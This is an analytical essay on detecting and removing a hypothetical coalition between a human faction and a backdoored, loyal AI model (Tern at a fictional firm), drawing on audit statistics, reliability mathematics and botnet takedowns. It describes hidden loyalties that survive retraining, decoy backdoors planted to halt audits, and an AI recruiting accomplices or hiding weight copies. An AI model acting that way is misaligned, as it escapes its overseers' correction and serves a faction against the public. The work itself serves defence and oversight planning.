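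Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents again is reassuring, because a search that missed them could easily have missed others. But signs of internet access, such as web addresses, are much easier to specify than signs of loyalty.

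### What a prosecution and an audit can give each other

No prosecution for a joint takeover has tested how investigators and auditors would work together, so the exchange described here is an inference from what each needs.

The principal's name might be the most useful thing police could give Tern's auditors. In Lamerton and Roger's static tests, testers found something only when they had that name. Messages and bank records could identify the person who expected to benefit. Police could also use search warrants to get the training records, access logs and saved versions of the model, which auditors with an ordinary account would not see. A conspirator's confession might reveal what triggers the model's loyalty.

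The list of plausible principals is short even before anyone confesses. A principal must have a use for the power a loyal model would bring, and must have access to the training pipeline, either directly or through an accomplice or hacker. *AI Integrity* names nation states, company insiders, misaligned AI systems and terrorist organisations as the main threats. Banerjee and Aarne leave out cybercriminals because they have easier ways to make money. At Larkmoor, auditors might start with the four conspirators, the company itself, the office of chief executive, and any government or minister that had grown unusually close to the faction.

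A short list of candidate principals greatly reduces the testing auditors have to do. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each candidate with each set of conditions that might bring out a loyalty, but they point out that a broad search would be impractical. If auditors need 20 conversations per combination and have 50 sets of conditions, testing 1,000 candidates would take a million conversations, while testing five would take 5,000.

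Fewer candidates also mean fewer false accusations. If the test wrongly implicates 5% of innocent candidates, testing 1,000 of them would produce about 50 false accusations. Testing five would have about a 23% chance of producing at least one, if errors were independent.

The police may have the wrong name, however, or the accused may be working for somebody else. Auditors who know whom the police suspect may also read too much into an ambiguous answer. As in a police identity parade, they could mix the suspects' names with those of uninvolved people and have someone who doesn't know which is which score the answers.

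In return, an audit can provide evidence for the trial. Auditors might compare saved versions of Tern and find that its loyalty first appeared after a particular change. Access logs could then show whose account made the change, and messages from the same day could show why. Each piece of evidence would be fairly weak alone, but together they could connect a person to a deliberate act.

An audit could also help a defendant. If it showed that the loyalty was present before the head of post-training joined Larkmoor, prosecutors would have to look for another culprit. Auditors therefore need to report results that weaken the case as well as those that strengthen it, and to preserve an unaltered copy of the model so that defence experts can repeat the tests.

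### How much a clean audit changes the odds

Proof of a faction raised the probability of a coalition in the earlier example to about 31%. Now suppose auditors examine Tern and find nothing. If *p* is the probability before the audit and *s* is the chance that the audit would catch a real loyalty, then, provided the audit never raises a false alarm:

P(coalition | clean audit) = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

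If an audit that would catch a real loyalty 40% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls from 31% to about 21%. If the audit would catch one only 10% of the time, the probability falls to about 29%, so the managers would know little more than before. The audit would have to catch about 88% of real loyalties to bring the probability below 5%, and about 98% to bring it below 1%.

Repeating an audit helps only if the second one could catch what the first one missed. If two independent audits, each with a 40% chance of catching a problem, both found nothing, the probability of a problem would fall to about 14%. But two teams asking similar questions could miss the same problem, and then the second clean result would add little. Having one team question the model while another inspects its training data is a better use of effort.

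The calculation also assumes that every coalition involves a loyalty the audit could catch. Tern might instead be misaligned or have made a private bargain with the chief executive. If only half of possible coalitions involved a built-in loyalty, an audit that catches 40% of such loyalties would catch only 20% of coalitions, and a clean result would lower the probability to about 26%.

A positive audit result may be a false alarm. Suppose the audit wrongly reports a loyalty in 5% of models that have none. A positive result from the 40% audit would then raise the probability of a coalition to about 78%. A positive result from the 10% audit would raise it to only about 47%, so the model would still be more likely innocent than not. Managers might be right to withdraw the model as a precaution on that result alone, but a prosecutor could not treat it as proof.

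All these detection rates are invented. To estimate a real one, auditors could test their methods on models with known hidden behaviours, as *AuditBench* does. But that rate might not hold for a loyalty that a well-funded faction had designed to avoid detection.

### What Anthropic's evidence could rule out

Even the best evidence an AI company can publish about its own models leaves a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR assessed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

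METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The reviewers placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

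METR's conclusion would be less reassuring at Larkmoor, because a model's limited ability is a weaker safeguard when a faction is helping it. That safeguard will weaken further as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), used extensive private data, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. But it covered the risk of AI speeding up AI research, so it does not fill the gaps in the evidence on misalignment. At Larkmoor, a veto like the one Anthropic had over the October review would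 let the chief executive suppress an audit that found an AI system was loyal to him.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have unknown, severe misalignment that affects them in every context. The kinds that matter most here, such as backdoors and narrow loyalties, would appear only in particular contexts. For severe misalignment of this kind, Anthropic argues only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that such misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Its argument that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low takes up less than a page of the public report.

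A good record in public use is decent evidence that an AI model doesn't misbehave often, but much weaker evidence that it isn't waiting for a password or for its principal's release. In a review of Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without major incidents. METR also doubted whether Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough, since the model might notice that it was being tested.

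### When to discard a model instead of clearing it

Responders can rarely prove that a model is safe, so they have to decide how much doubt they can accept. Let *p* be the remaining probability of a hidden loyalty, *H* the harm of keeping a disloyal model in use, and *R* the cost of replacing the model. If the replacement is safe, they should discard the model when:

*pH* > *R*

If *H* is 100 and *R* is 5 (also invented figures), they should keep Tern only if the probability is below 5%. Neither clean audit in the earlier example brings it close to that. If Tern were only writing advertisements, *H* might be 10, and keeping it would make sense unless a loyalty were more likely than not. The ministry could therefore be right to discard a model that another customer reasonably keeps. Larkmoor has more reason than most customers to be cautious, because a model it uses for research can influence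 its successors.

Trying to clear Tern makes the most sense if the faction had little opportunity to tamper with it and the records are complete. For example, logs stored outside the company might show that none of the four touched the training pipeline, and saved versions of the model might confirm it. Clearing Tern could also work if the conspirators revealed a single narrow backdoor and auditors could show that it was the only change. In both cases the auditors know what they are looking for and have records that the suspects could not edit.

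Discarding Tern is safer when the people under suspicion controlled both the training and the tests, as they did at Larkmoor, and the relevant logs have expired. The auditors could spend months questioning Tern without making up for the missing records. Discarding Tern is also the better choice when it helps design weapons or train another model, because the damage might be irreversible by the time anyone discovered a mistake.

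If auditors find a loyalty and engineers retrain Tern until the loyalty no longer appears, it may still be there, because hidden behaviour can survive retraining. Tern may also have another loyalty that the auditors haven't found. A faction might even add one that is easy to find so that auditors stop looking. Retraining could be enough for a low-stakes use, but the ministry would need unusually good evidence to justify trusting Tern again.

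Once Larkmoor has withdrawn every copy of Tern and given one to independent investigators as evidence, it needs a replacement the faction could not have influenced. Tern 2 would not qualify because Tern helped to train it. An older Larkmoor model might qualify if the company finished it before any of the four had access, and so might a model from another developer. *AI Integrity* suggests that governments buy from several developers so that staff can use one company's model to check another's work. A ministry that had done this could discard Tern without returning all its intelligence work to human officials.

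If responders discarded every suspect model, a competitor or faction could plant a few suspicious messages to get a sound model withdrawn, perhaps so that the ministry would switch to one the attacker controlled. Responders can suspend a model quickly on weak evidence if they can restore it later, but before discarding it permanently, they should check where the accusation came from and who would supply the replacement.

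## How the remaining side rebuilds the other

If Larkmoor shuts Tern down but leaves the faction in place, the head of post-training can restore the model from a saved checkpoint. If police arrest the faction but leave Tern running, a capable enough Tern might find other people to work with. Responders who remove one side at a time therefore have to find the second side before it replaces the first.

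A small mathematical model illustrates how much depends on the speed of replacement. Nobody has measured its rates for a human–AI coalition, and the figures here are invented.

### A model of removal and rebuilding

Suppose responders find and remove each active side at a rate λ, so removing a given side takes an average time of 1/λ. While only one side remains, it restores the other at a rate μ, so restoration takes an average time of 1/μ. The attempt ends when both sides are gone at the same time.

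Engineers use the same mathematics for equipment with a spare. Li (2016), in *Reliability Calculation of a Parallel Redundant System*, considers two units that can each do the whole job, such as a pair of cooling fans, and calculates how long it takes before both are broken at once. Unlike engineers, responders to a takeover want that time to be short.

Let T₂ be the average time until both sides are gone if both are active now, and T₁ the average time if only one is. With both active, responders may find either, so the first removal takes 1/(2λ):

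T₂ = 1/(2λ) + T₁

With one side active, the next event comes after 1/(λ + μ) on average. It is a rebuild with probability μ/(λ + μ), and then the responders are back where they started:

T₁ = 1/(λ + μ) + T₂ × μ/(λ + μ)

Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for T₂ gives:

T₂ = (λ + μ)/(2λ²) + 1/λ = (3λ + μ)/(2λ²)

This is also Li's formula for two identical repairable units. The term (λ + μ)/(2λ²) is the time with both sides active, and 1/λ is the time with only one active.

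If removing one side takes six months on average and rebuilding it takes one month, the responders need an average of 27 months to remove both. On average, both sides are active for 21 of those months, spread over seven separate periods of three months each, including the one at the start.

Without rebuilding, the responders would need nine months, and both sides would be active for only three of them. One side is active alone for six months with or without rebuilding, so rebuilding adds 18 months in which the people and the AI can work together.

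### Waiting to remove both sides together

Responders could instead leave the first side alone when they find it, keep looking for the other, and remove both on the same day. Finding the first side takes 1/(2λ) and finding the second takes another 1/λ, or nine months in total in the example. Removing both at once leaves neither side to rebuild the other, but both stay active for the whole nine months.

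Waiting therefore never takes longer overall, but it can leave the coalition with both sides active for longer. It shortens that time only if (λ + μ)/(2λ²) exceeds 3/(2λ), that is, when μ is greater than 2λ. In the example, the coalition would have to rebuild a lost side in less than three months on average. If rebuilding took longer, responders would do better to remove each side as they found it.

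The coalition might also succeed while the responders wait. Suppose that a takeover succeeds at a constant rate σ whenever both sides are active, and that neither side can manage it alone. The chance that the takeover succeeds before the responders finish is then:

Removing sides one at a time: σ(λ + μ) / (2λ² + σ(λ + μ))

Waiting for both: σ(3λ + σ) / (2λ² + σ(3λ + σ))

The last column of this table assumes that σ is 2% a month. The two columns measured in months don't account for the possibility of a successful takeover.

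| Response | Months until both sides are gone | Months with both active | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, no rebuilding | 9 | 3 | 6% |
| One at a time, rebuilding in one month | 27 | 21 | 30% |
| Waiting, then removing both together | 9 | 9 | 16% |

Waiting roughly halves the danger from a coalition that rebuilds in a month, but it nearly triples the danger from one that cannot rebuild. The two formulas imply that waiting is safer only when μ exceeds 2λ + σ, so the case for it weakens as the takeover gets closer. For a coalition that rebuilds in a month, waiting is safer only if success takes more than about six weeks of joint work on average. If it takes only one month, the takeover succeeds about 95% of the time when responders remove one side at a time and 96% when they wait.

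### What the model leaves out

The model has no memory. *Chapter 5. Markov Methods*, Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides on reliability, explains that the next step in such a process depends only on its present state, not on how it got there. Real responders who had found Tern once would know better where to look the second time, and the faction would know what had given Tern away.

It also treats the two searches as unrelated, although a clue to one side often leads to the other. Reliability engineers try to prevent common cause failures, in which a single event breaks several units at once, but responders would like to cause one. If whatever exposes the first side also exposes the other one time in ten, and responders then remove both immediately, the average time until both are gone falls from 27 months to 16.5. At Larkmoor, records showing who changed Tern's post-training could give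 responders a lead on both sides.

Another simplification is that rebuilding starts only after one side has been removed. A careful faction would prepare earlier, by hiding a copy of the weights or training a second AI, and a careful AI might cultivate new contacts while its first partners were still free. The model also treats each side as either wholly present or absent, although police might arrest only three of four conspirators.

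Finally, waiting works only if the coalition doesn't notice that anyone is watching. If Larkmoor's head of model testing learned that the board had seen the gaps in the ministry's summaries, the faction could hide evidence, move the weights or bring its plans forward. A leak becomes more likely the longer the responders wait and the more people they tell.

### Restoring an AI and recruiting people

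In the model so far, each side rebuilds the other at the same speed, but restoring an AI system and replacing a group of conspirators are very different tasks. No study has measured how long either would take, so the comparison here is inference.

A faction that has copied the model's weights might have it running again within hours or days, whereas a faction without a copy could need months to adapt or train another model.

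A simple backdoor cannot recruit anyone. In that direction the rebuilding rate is zero, unless somebody else happens to learn the trigger.

A capable AI that has its own goals, or is loyal to its imprisoned principal, might recruit new accomplices. It would need a way to contact people and something to offer them, such as money or useful information. But anyone it contacts could report it. Suppose 10% of the people it asks agree to help, 20% report it and the rest ignore it. Its chance of gaining one accomplice before anybody reports it is 0.10/0.30, or one in three. Its chance of gaining four, enough to replace Larkmoor's faction, is about 1%. The AI could improve these odds by choosing people carefully or giving them ordinary-looking tasks without telling them the purpose.

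Li also derives a version of the formula for unequal rates. If the faction restores the AI at a rate α, and the AI replaces the faction at a rate φ, the average time with both sides active is:

(λ + α)(λ + φ) / (λ²(2λ + α + φ))

In the following table, removal stays at six months and the faction can restore the AI in one month. Only the AI's speed at replacing people varies.

| Time the AI needs to replace the faction | Months until both sides are gone | Months with both active |
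|---|---|---|
| It never can | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| 12 months | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| 6 months | 15.3 | 9.3 |
| 1 month | 27 | 21 |

If the AI cannot recruit, nobody replaces the people police arrest, so both sides are active together for less than six months, however quickly the faction restores the AI. Waiting nine months to catch both would then be a mistake. If the AI can replace its human partners in less than about six and a half months, waiting becomes the better policy, leaving aside the risk of a takeover during the wait.

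The choice between the two policies may therefore depend on how well AI systems can recruit people, which is also the least understood of the rates. Responders may not know which kind of AI they face. If they treat a scheming model as a simple backdoor, they will underestimate how soon it could get human help again.

### Four takedowns and what they left behind

Cybercrime is a partial test, because groups have long used automated systems to commit crimes, and police and technology companies have tried to stop them. Many of these groups run a botnet, a network of infected computers or household devices that carries out its operators' commands. The operators resemble a faction and the botnet its AI side.

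In October 2020 Microsoft obtained a court order against TrickBot, a botnet that criminals used to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. Microsoft wanted to make such attacks harder because they threatened the coming US elections, according to its *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020). According to Vumetric's *Microsoft Says Most TrickBot Servers Are Down* (2020), Microsoft and its partners had taken down 62 of the botnet's original 69 servers by 18 October. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft took down 58 of those, bringing the total to 120 of 128, or 94%.

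The operation left the operators free and a few servers working. CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* locates those servers in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan. Researchers had reported renewed activity within about a week of Microsoft's legal action, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft: 94% of Trickbot's infrastructure disabled*. The security company Intel 471 judged that the operators would have little trouble rebuilding the botnet even if somebody cleaned every infected computer, and thought TrickBot was unlikely to shut down without successful action by law enforcement.

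Microsoft kept the number of servers low by going back to court as new ones appeared. In the model's terms, it raised λ for the automated side to match a very high μ. This can work as long as the responders continue, and a few weeks may be enough when the danger is tied to a fixed date, such as an election.

The police went further against Emotet, a botnet used to deliver other criminals' malware. In January 2021 an international operation took over its servers and arrested two people. German police then used the captured servers to send infected devices a program that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April, according to HKCERT (2021), Hong Kong's computer emergency response team. Together, these steps removed the servers, the infections and at least some of the people involved.

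Emotet was inactive for nearly ten months. The Hacker News (2021) reported that a researcher had detected a new version on 14 November, and Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, describes fresh Emotet emails from the following day. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that the gang's remaining members relied on the TrickBot gang to infect the first machines of their new network. TrickBot had lost 94% of its known servers a year earlier, but had recovered enough by then to help rebuild another botnet.

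My two-sided model does not account for outside allies. A faction at Larkmoor might get a model from a rival company or a foreign government that had not taken part in the original attempt. Responders who had removed every person involved and every copy of Tern could face the same plot again.

The operation against LockBit damaged the criminals' relations with one another as well as their machines. LockBit's core group supplied ransomware to affiliates, who carried out the attacks. On 20 February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency took control of the system the group used to run its business and the website where it threatened to publish stolen data. Global Initiative, an organisation that studies organised crime, reports that the operation took down 34 servers and 14,000 accounts, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, and led to the arrest of three affiliates in Poland and Ukraine.

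Enough of LockBit remained for it to return seven days after the police operation, according to Cisco Talos, a security research team. But Trend Micro, another security company, found that LockBit's activity after the operation showed significant damage, whatever the group claimed. The police had exposed information about affiliates, which may have made criminals less willing to trust the group or work together. A year after the operation, Computer Weekly's *A landscape forever altered?* (2025) described a lasting impact on the ransomware business.

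LockBit therefore replaced its servers much faster than it could repair its reputation. A faction also depends on trust, so an investigation that showed its members what the others had been hiding might slow their recovery even if some members stayed free. Evidence that one member had made a private bargain with the AI could be especially damaging.

The Mirai program survived after prosecutors removed the people behind it. Mirai infected hundreds of thousands of devices and used them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which overload a website or network with traffic. In September 2016 it used 145,000 devices to attack the French hosting company OVH, according to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025). That autumn one of its creators, Paras Jha, posted the source code on a criminal forum. According to court documents quoted by Vice, Jha wanted to be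 able to deny responsibility if police found the code on the creators' computers.

Jha and his partners pleaded guilty in 2017. By then other criminals were already using versions of the code, the US Justice Department says, and they have continued to do so. *New Tengu botnet uses hardware watchdog for advanced persistence* (SC Media, 2026) reported a new descendant in July 2026, and *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) reported another in August. US authorities disrupted Moobot, an older variant, in 2024. Two years later, *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) reported that its source code was on an exposed server, along with records of current attacks.

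New people found Mirai because it was useful, even though it could not recruit anyone. Similarly, an AI that never seeks new human partners may still gain them if its leaked weights are within reach of people who want what it can do.

The four cases suggest that removing more parts delays recovery for longer, since Emotet lost the most and was gone longer than TrickBot or LockBit. But four cases that differ in many other ways cannot establish this. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a paper on the networks that deliver malware, argues that if responders take a botnet down incompletely or fail to prosecute its operators, the operators may revive it in a form that is harder to attack.

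### Preparing before the raid

In a more recent case, operators began rebuilding their botnets before the botnets had been removed. Kimwolf is a botnet made up largely of Android television boxes and is closely related to another called Aisuru. Researchers at the network company Lumen spent four months blocking more than 550 of the two botnets' control servers. Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* reports that the operators restored service within a few hours each time.

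In March 2026 the US and its partners acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) reports that investigators seized internet domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure. Two months later, in May, police in Canada arrested the man they believed was the network's leader, which extended the response from the infrastructure to the human side.

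But a new version of Kimwolf had been running since February. Clubic's *Boîtiers Android TV : Kimwolf renaît avec une méthode d'attaque inédite* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found that the new version looked up its control servers through a public blockchain directory, so no company could be forced to delete the entry. The researchers could not tell whether the original operators had built the new version or another group was using the name.

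If the original operators built the replacement, they were already abandoning the servers that investigators seized, and even simultaneous action in March might have missed it. For Larkmoor, this is a reason to ask, before anyone moves against Tern, where else the faction has been working, since the faction could already be relying on Tern 2.

### What police action did to DDoS-for-hire services

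The best measurements concern services that sell DDoS attacks for a few dollars a month. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied two waves of police action against these services, using web traffic, four sets of attack records and messages on criminal forums. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank the services beforehand.

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 services, about half of those then operating. Police in the US and Britain also arrested seven people. Twenty-three never came back, but the other 25 services returned after a median of 19 hours, mostly under nearly identical names.

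On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 11 services, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours. The nine repeat targets took a median of one hour to get a working site online after registering a new domain, compared with eight hours for the services that returned after the first wave. The samples are too small for a reliable statistical test, but the change is consistent with survivors learning from each removal.

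Services that returned drew 80% to 90% fewer visits at their new sites than at their old ones. Yet the total number of attacks recovered. The first wave reduced it by 20% to 40% for about six weeks at most, with a statistically significant effect on the type of attack most associated with these services. The second wave had no significant effect. Even the first reduction may overstate the effect of the police action, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway.

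Vu and colleagues found that much of the recovery came from small new services, while two large ones, responsible for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves. Customers still wanted attacks, so others supplied them. The nearest equivalent in a takeover would be a second faction that saw the first one fail and still wanted power.

The effect of a similar operation in December 2018 had also lasted only a few weeks. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019) studied the FBI's seizure of 15 sites and found that a replacement for one of them was among the million most popular websites within three days. Someone had registered the replacement's domain six months earlier and left it unused until the seizure.

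The services that returned in May 2023 took an average of about two days to do so. In the model, if responders still needed six months to remove each side, rebuilding in two days would increase the time until both were gone from 27 months to about 23 years. Waiting and removing both together would still take nine months. This comparison exaggerates the coalition's strength because the model treats a service that has lost most of its visitors as fully restored, and because nearly half of the services in the first wave never returned.

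Police have since widened their efforts. In April 2026, authorities in 21 countries took down 53 domains, arrested four people and sent warnings to more than 75,000 suspected customers, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). In September the US seized NightmareStresser, a service responsible for hundreds of thousands of actual or attempted attacks since 2022, according to Markovic's *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (2026). Authorities had already seized one of its domains in 2022. The Justice Department would not say whether anybody had been arrested, according to Greig's *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (2026). Over eight years the department had seized more than 100 domains tied to such services and charged 12 people.

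Attacks on European organisations fell by 42% in the first half of 2026 but reached new highs in intensity, according to data from the security company Link11 cited in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026). Woollacott gives law enforcement some of the credit for the fall. But Help Net Security reports that the number of DDoS attacks worldwide more than doubled in 2025, to 47.1 million. Neither figure isolates the effect of police action.

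### Where the comparison fails

Vu and colleagues note that millions of machines remained infected years after defenders cut off Conficker, one of the largest botnets, from its operators. Botnets have no goals, so those machines did not look for new operators. Cybercrime can therefore provide evidence about how quickly people replace their machines, but not about how quickly an AI could replace its people. That second rate matters most in choosing between waiting and acting at once, and it remains a guess.

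The operators also didn't control the state or the company investigating them. Microsoft could ask a court for one order after another because TrickBot had no power over the judges. A faction that controlled a ministry or an AI company could delay the search for both sides, so λ might be much lower than it is for criminals. Mirai comes closest to this problem, since Jha and another of its authors had founded a company that sold protection against DDoS attacks, but they had no power over the police.

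In other respects a coalition could be easier to stop than a botnet. Botnet operators may live in countries that will not arrest them, whereas Larkmoor's four work in known offices. Malware is small and runs on other people's devices, while an advanced AI model needs expensive computing power that a company or government may be able to trace. A faction that had lost its data centre might therefore need longer to rebuild than the hours Kimwolf took, though hours could be realistic if it had already copied the weights elsewhere.

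Losing the race also has different consequences. Police can repeat an operation when a criminal service returns, and even a six-week reduction in attacks protects some victims. A six-week delay would help responders to a takeover only if they used it to find the other side. If the coalition succeeded after the delay, the people in power could stop any further operation against them.

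## Acting against both sides: order, powers and safeguards

Suppose Larkmoor's board gets both clues in the same week. A ministry official complains about the gaps in Tern's intelligence summaries, and an employee hands over the message about pushing officials out. Three directors with no ties to the four conspirators take the complaint and the message to a prosecutor. Because either side could rebuild the other if left free, they decide to prepare for a few days and then act against both at once.

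Nobody has carried out a remedy like this, so the steps here are inferences. They draw on official guidance for removing intruders from computer networks, where responders must also deal with people and machines together.

### A joint remedy, step by step

Jermaine Roebuck of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has seen organisations struggle to find the right steps for defending their networks and put them in the right order, MeriTalk reports. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool*, a planning aid, distinguishes eradication, which removes technical traces such as malware, from eviction, a coordinated effort to remove the intruder and prevent a return. A remedy that acts against both the humans and the AI in a takeover attempt needs to include both eradication and eviction.

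CISA had to plan an eviction after Russia's foreign intelligence service tampered with Orion, a network-management product made by the company SolarWinds. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* divides the work into preparation, removal and later checks. The aim, according to Goldstein (2021), in *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats*, was to make it less likely that the intruder would keep a foothold. Larkmoor's version has five steps:

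| Step | Human side | AI side |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Copy messages, payments and access records | Copy weights, saved versions, training data, change logs and agents' notes |
| Suspend | Close accounts and remove authority over staff | Pause every copy, cancel its keys and halt Tern 2 |
| Replace | Appoint acting managers from outside the suspects' teams | Move essential work to officials or another supplier's model |
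| Investigate | Interview witnesses and obtain warrants | Audit the model and its records |
| Decide | Prosecute, dismiss or reinstate | Discard or restore |

The directors cannot ask the head of post-training for copies of the weights, and they must assume that Tern can read anything on the company's network. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) advises agencies to run their defensive systems separately from the rest of the network, to warn affected users by phone instead of email, and to avoid tipping off the attacker. Larkmoor's directors therefore meet in person. The prosecutor gets a court order addressed to the data-centre company that stores Larkmoor's backups. The data-centre company's staff copy everything, including the pipeline records that were about to expire.

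The defence contractor's copy of Tern is unusually valuable as evidence, because nobody at Larkmoor could have changed it since delivery.

CISA also tells responders who need to examine a machine to copy its active memory and its disks. Tern's equivalent of active memory is the conversation, unfinished tasks and notes that each running copy holds. Engineers should pause the agents and copy this material before shutting them down.

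The suspensions have to happen at the same time. Tern monitors activity inside the company, so it might notice if the four lost their accounts first. If Tern were suspended first, an alert would reach the head of post-training within minutes. So one person gives the signal, and separate teams act at Larkmoor, the ministry and the contractor. The board also tells the bank and the data-centre company that the chief executive can no longer give them instructions. The four stay on full pay, and no one has yet declared them guilty.

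By then, the ministry has tested another developer's model for routine work and assigned its most sensitive intelligence work to officials. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, advises organisations to check backups for signs of compromise before using them and to restore essential services in the right order. An older Larkmoor model trained by the two technical heads would fail such a check. The company's other AI agents stay paused until an outside monitor can replace Tern in watching them.

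Police and auditors then work from one timeline. Suppose the pipeline records show that the head of post-training's account changed a dataset at 23:40, but the door records show that the account's owner left the building at 18:00. Engineers who saw only the pipeline records would have blamed the head of post-training. With both records, investigators can ask whether a colleague, an intruder or Tern was using the account.

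Decisions about the people and the model can come at different times. A court might clear the director of government contracts while auditors are still examining Tern. The company could also discard Tern long before the trial ends, provided a sealed copy remains available for appeals. Larkmoor also has to keep watching. Steve Alder of The HIPAA Journal reports that CISA's SolarWinds guidance included steps for the 60 days after eviction, because the intruder had shown "extreme patience". A fixed period might not be enough for Tern, because a hidden copy loyal to the chief executive could stay inactive until his trial or release. Investigators should plan extra checks around those dates.

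### Why freezing comes before deletion

Freezing a disloyal model, which means stopping it from acting while keeping it intact, gives nearly all the immediate protection of destroying it and preserves evidence. It is therefore the better first step, even though people who have just discovered the disloyalty will probably want to destroy the model. The company can restart a frozen model if the accusation turns out to be false, and if it is true, engineers can use the weights to test whether Tern 2 has inherited the problem.

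Deletion can also end the search too soon. After an announcement that Tern no longer exists, few people would look for a checkpoint on somebody's private drive. Investigators who keep a reference copy can recognise any other copy they find.

Official guidance follows the same order. NIST places containment, which keeps an incident from spreading, before eradication, and tells organisations to consider a possible prosecution when deciding what evidence to keep. It also warns against the practice of letting an intruder continue in an isolated environment to watch them and collect more evidence, because the intruder may gain further access during the delay. Leaving Tern at work in the ministry to see what it did next would carry the same risk.

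The prosecutor could encrypt the sealed copy of the model and divide the key between the court and an outside laboratory, so that neither could restart it alone. Police should delete a copy immediately only if it is on a server that they cannot seize and that the faction could switch on within the hour, and only if an identical copy is already safe.

### XZ Utils: one contributor and two years of code

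In 2024 software developers had to remove both a contributor and that contributor's work from XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included with most versions of the Linux operating system. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, won the trust of its volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin, and gained the authority to publish new versions. Two versions published in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that could have given an attacker control of some servers. The backdoor was in ordinary software, not in a model's weights. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second too long, and disclosed it on 29 March.

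GitHub, which hosted the code, suspended Jia Tan's account, and Linux distributors moved their users back to older versions. Suspending the account alone would have left the backdoor on every machine that had installed the new versions, and Jia Tan could have published another if the distributors had only replaced those versions.

Nobody knew at first which earlier versions were safe, because Jia Tan had made hundreds of changes over two years. Some developers wanted to return to the last version that predated them. Collin instead reviewed the changes and released a cleaned version two months later. He found that one change, separate from the backdoor, had disabled a security feature. Developers of another program, libarchive, reversed a change that the same account had made to it in 2021.

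GitHub suspended Collin's account along with Jia Tan's, although Collin was innocent. It also closed the project's public page, which removed the main public copy of the code just when researchers wanted to examine it. GitHub later restored Collin's account and the page. The mistake did little lasting harm because GitHub had only suspended the accounts and had kept the files.

At Larkmoor, the head of post-training corresponds to Jia Tan, and all that person's changes to Tern's training correspond to Jia Tan's two years of code. Larkmoor is in a worse position, however, because Collin could read each change and understand what it did, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Jia Tan was also probably a false name, so removing the human side meant closing an account, and whoever was behind it could come back under another name.

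### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of the company's own AI tools. The response therefore had to cover people, machines and the tool, even though this was a theft rather than a takeover and the AI had no known loyalty to the hackers.

Binance's partial fix after one attack left it open to another. In June an engineer who worked on the company's digital wallets installed software that hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced his device and reset his credentials, but the hackers already knew his role and his colleagues' names, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026). In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer. After two interviews he downloaded a test assignment onto a company computer, and Binance's security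 software did not detect the malware in it.

On 20 October the hackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One belonged to the engineer they had targeted in June, and nine days later they used his credentials to start the theft.

Binance was slow to stop the hackers partly because it had no procedures ready for revoking access. The company admitted that staff lost valuable time inventing them during the attack (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*). The hackers moved one cryptocurrency out of five wallets in four minutes and were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft (The Straits Times, 2026, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*). Larkmoor's directors would have a similar problem if they waited until the morning of the suspension to ask how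 to cancel Tern's keys.

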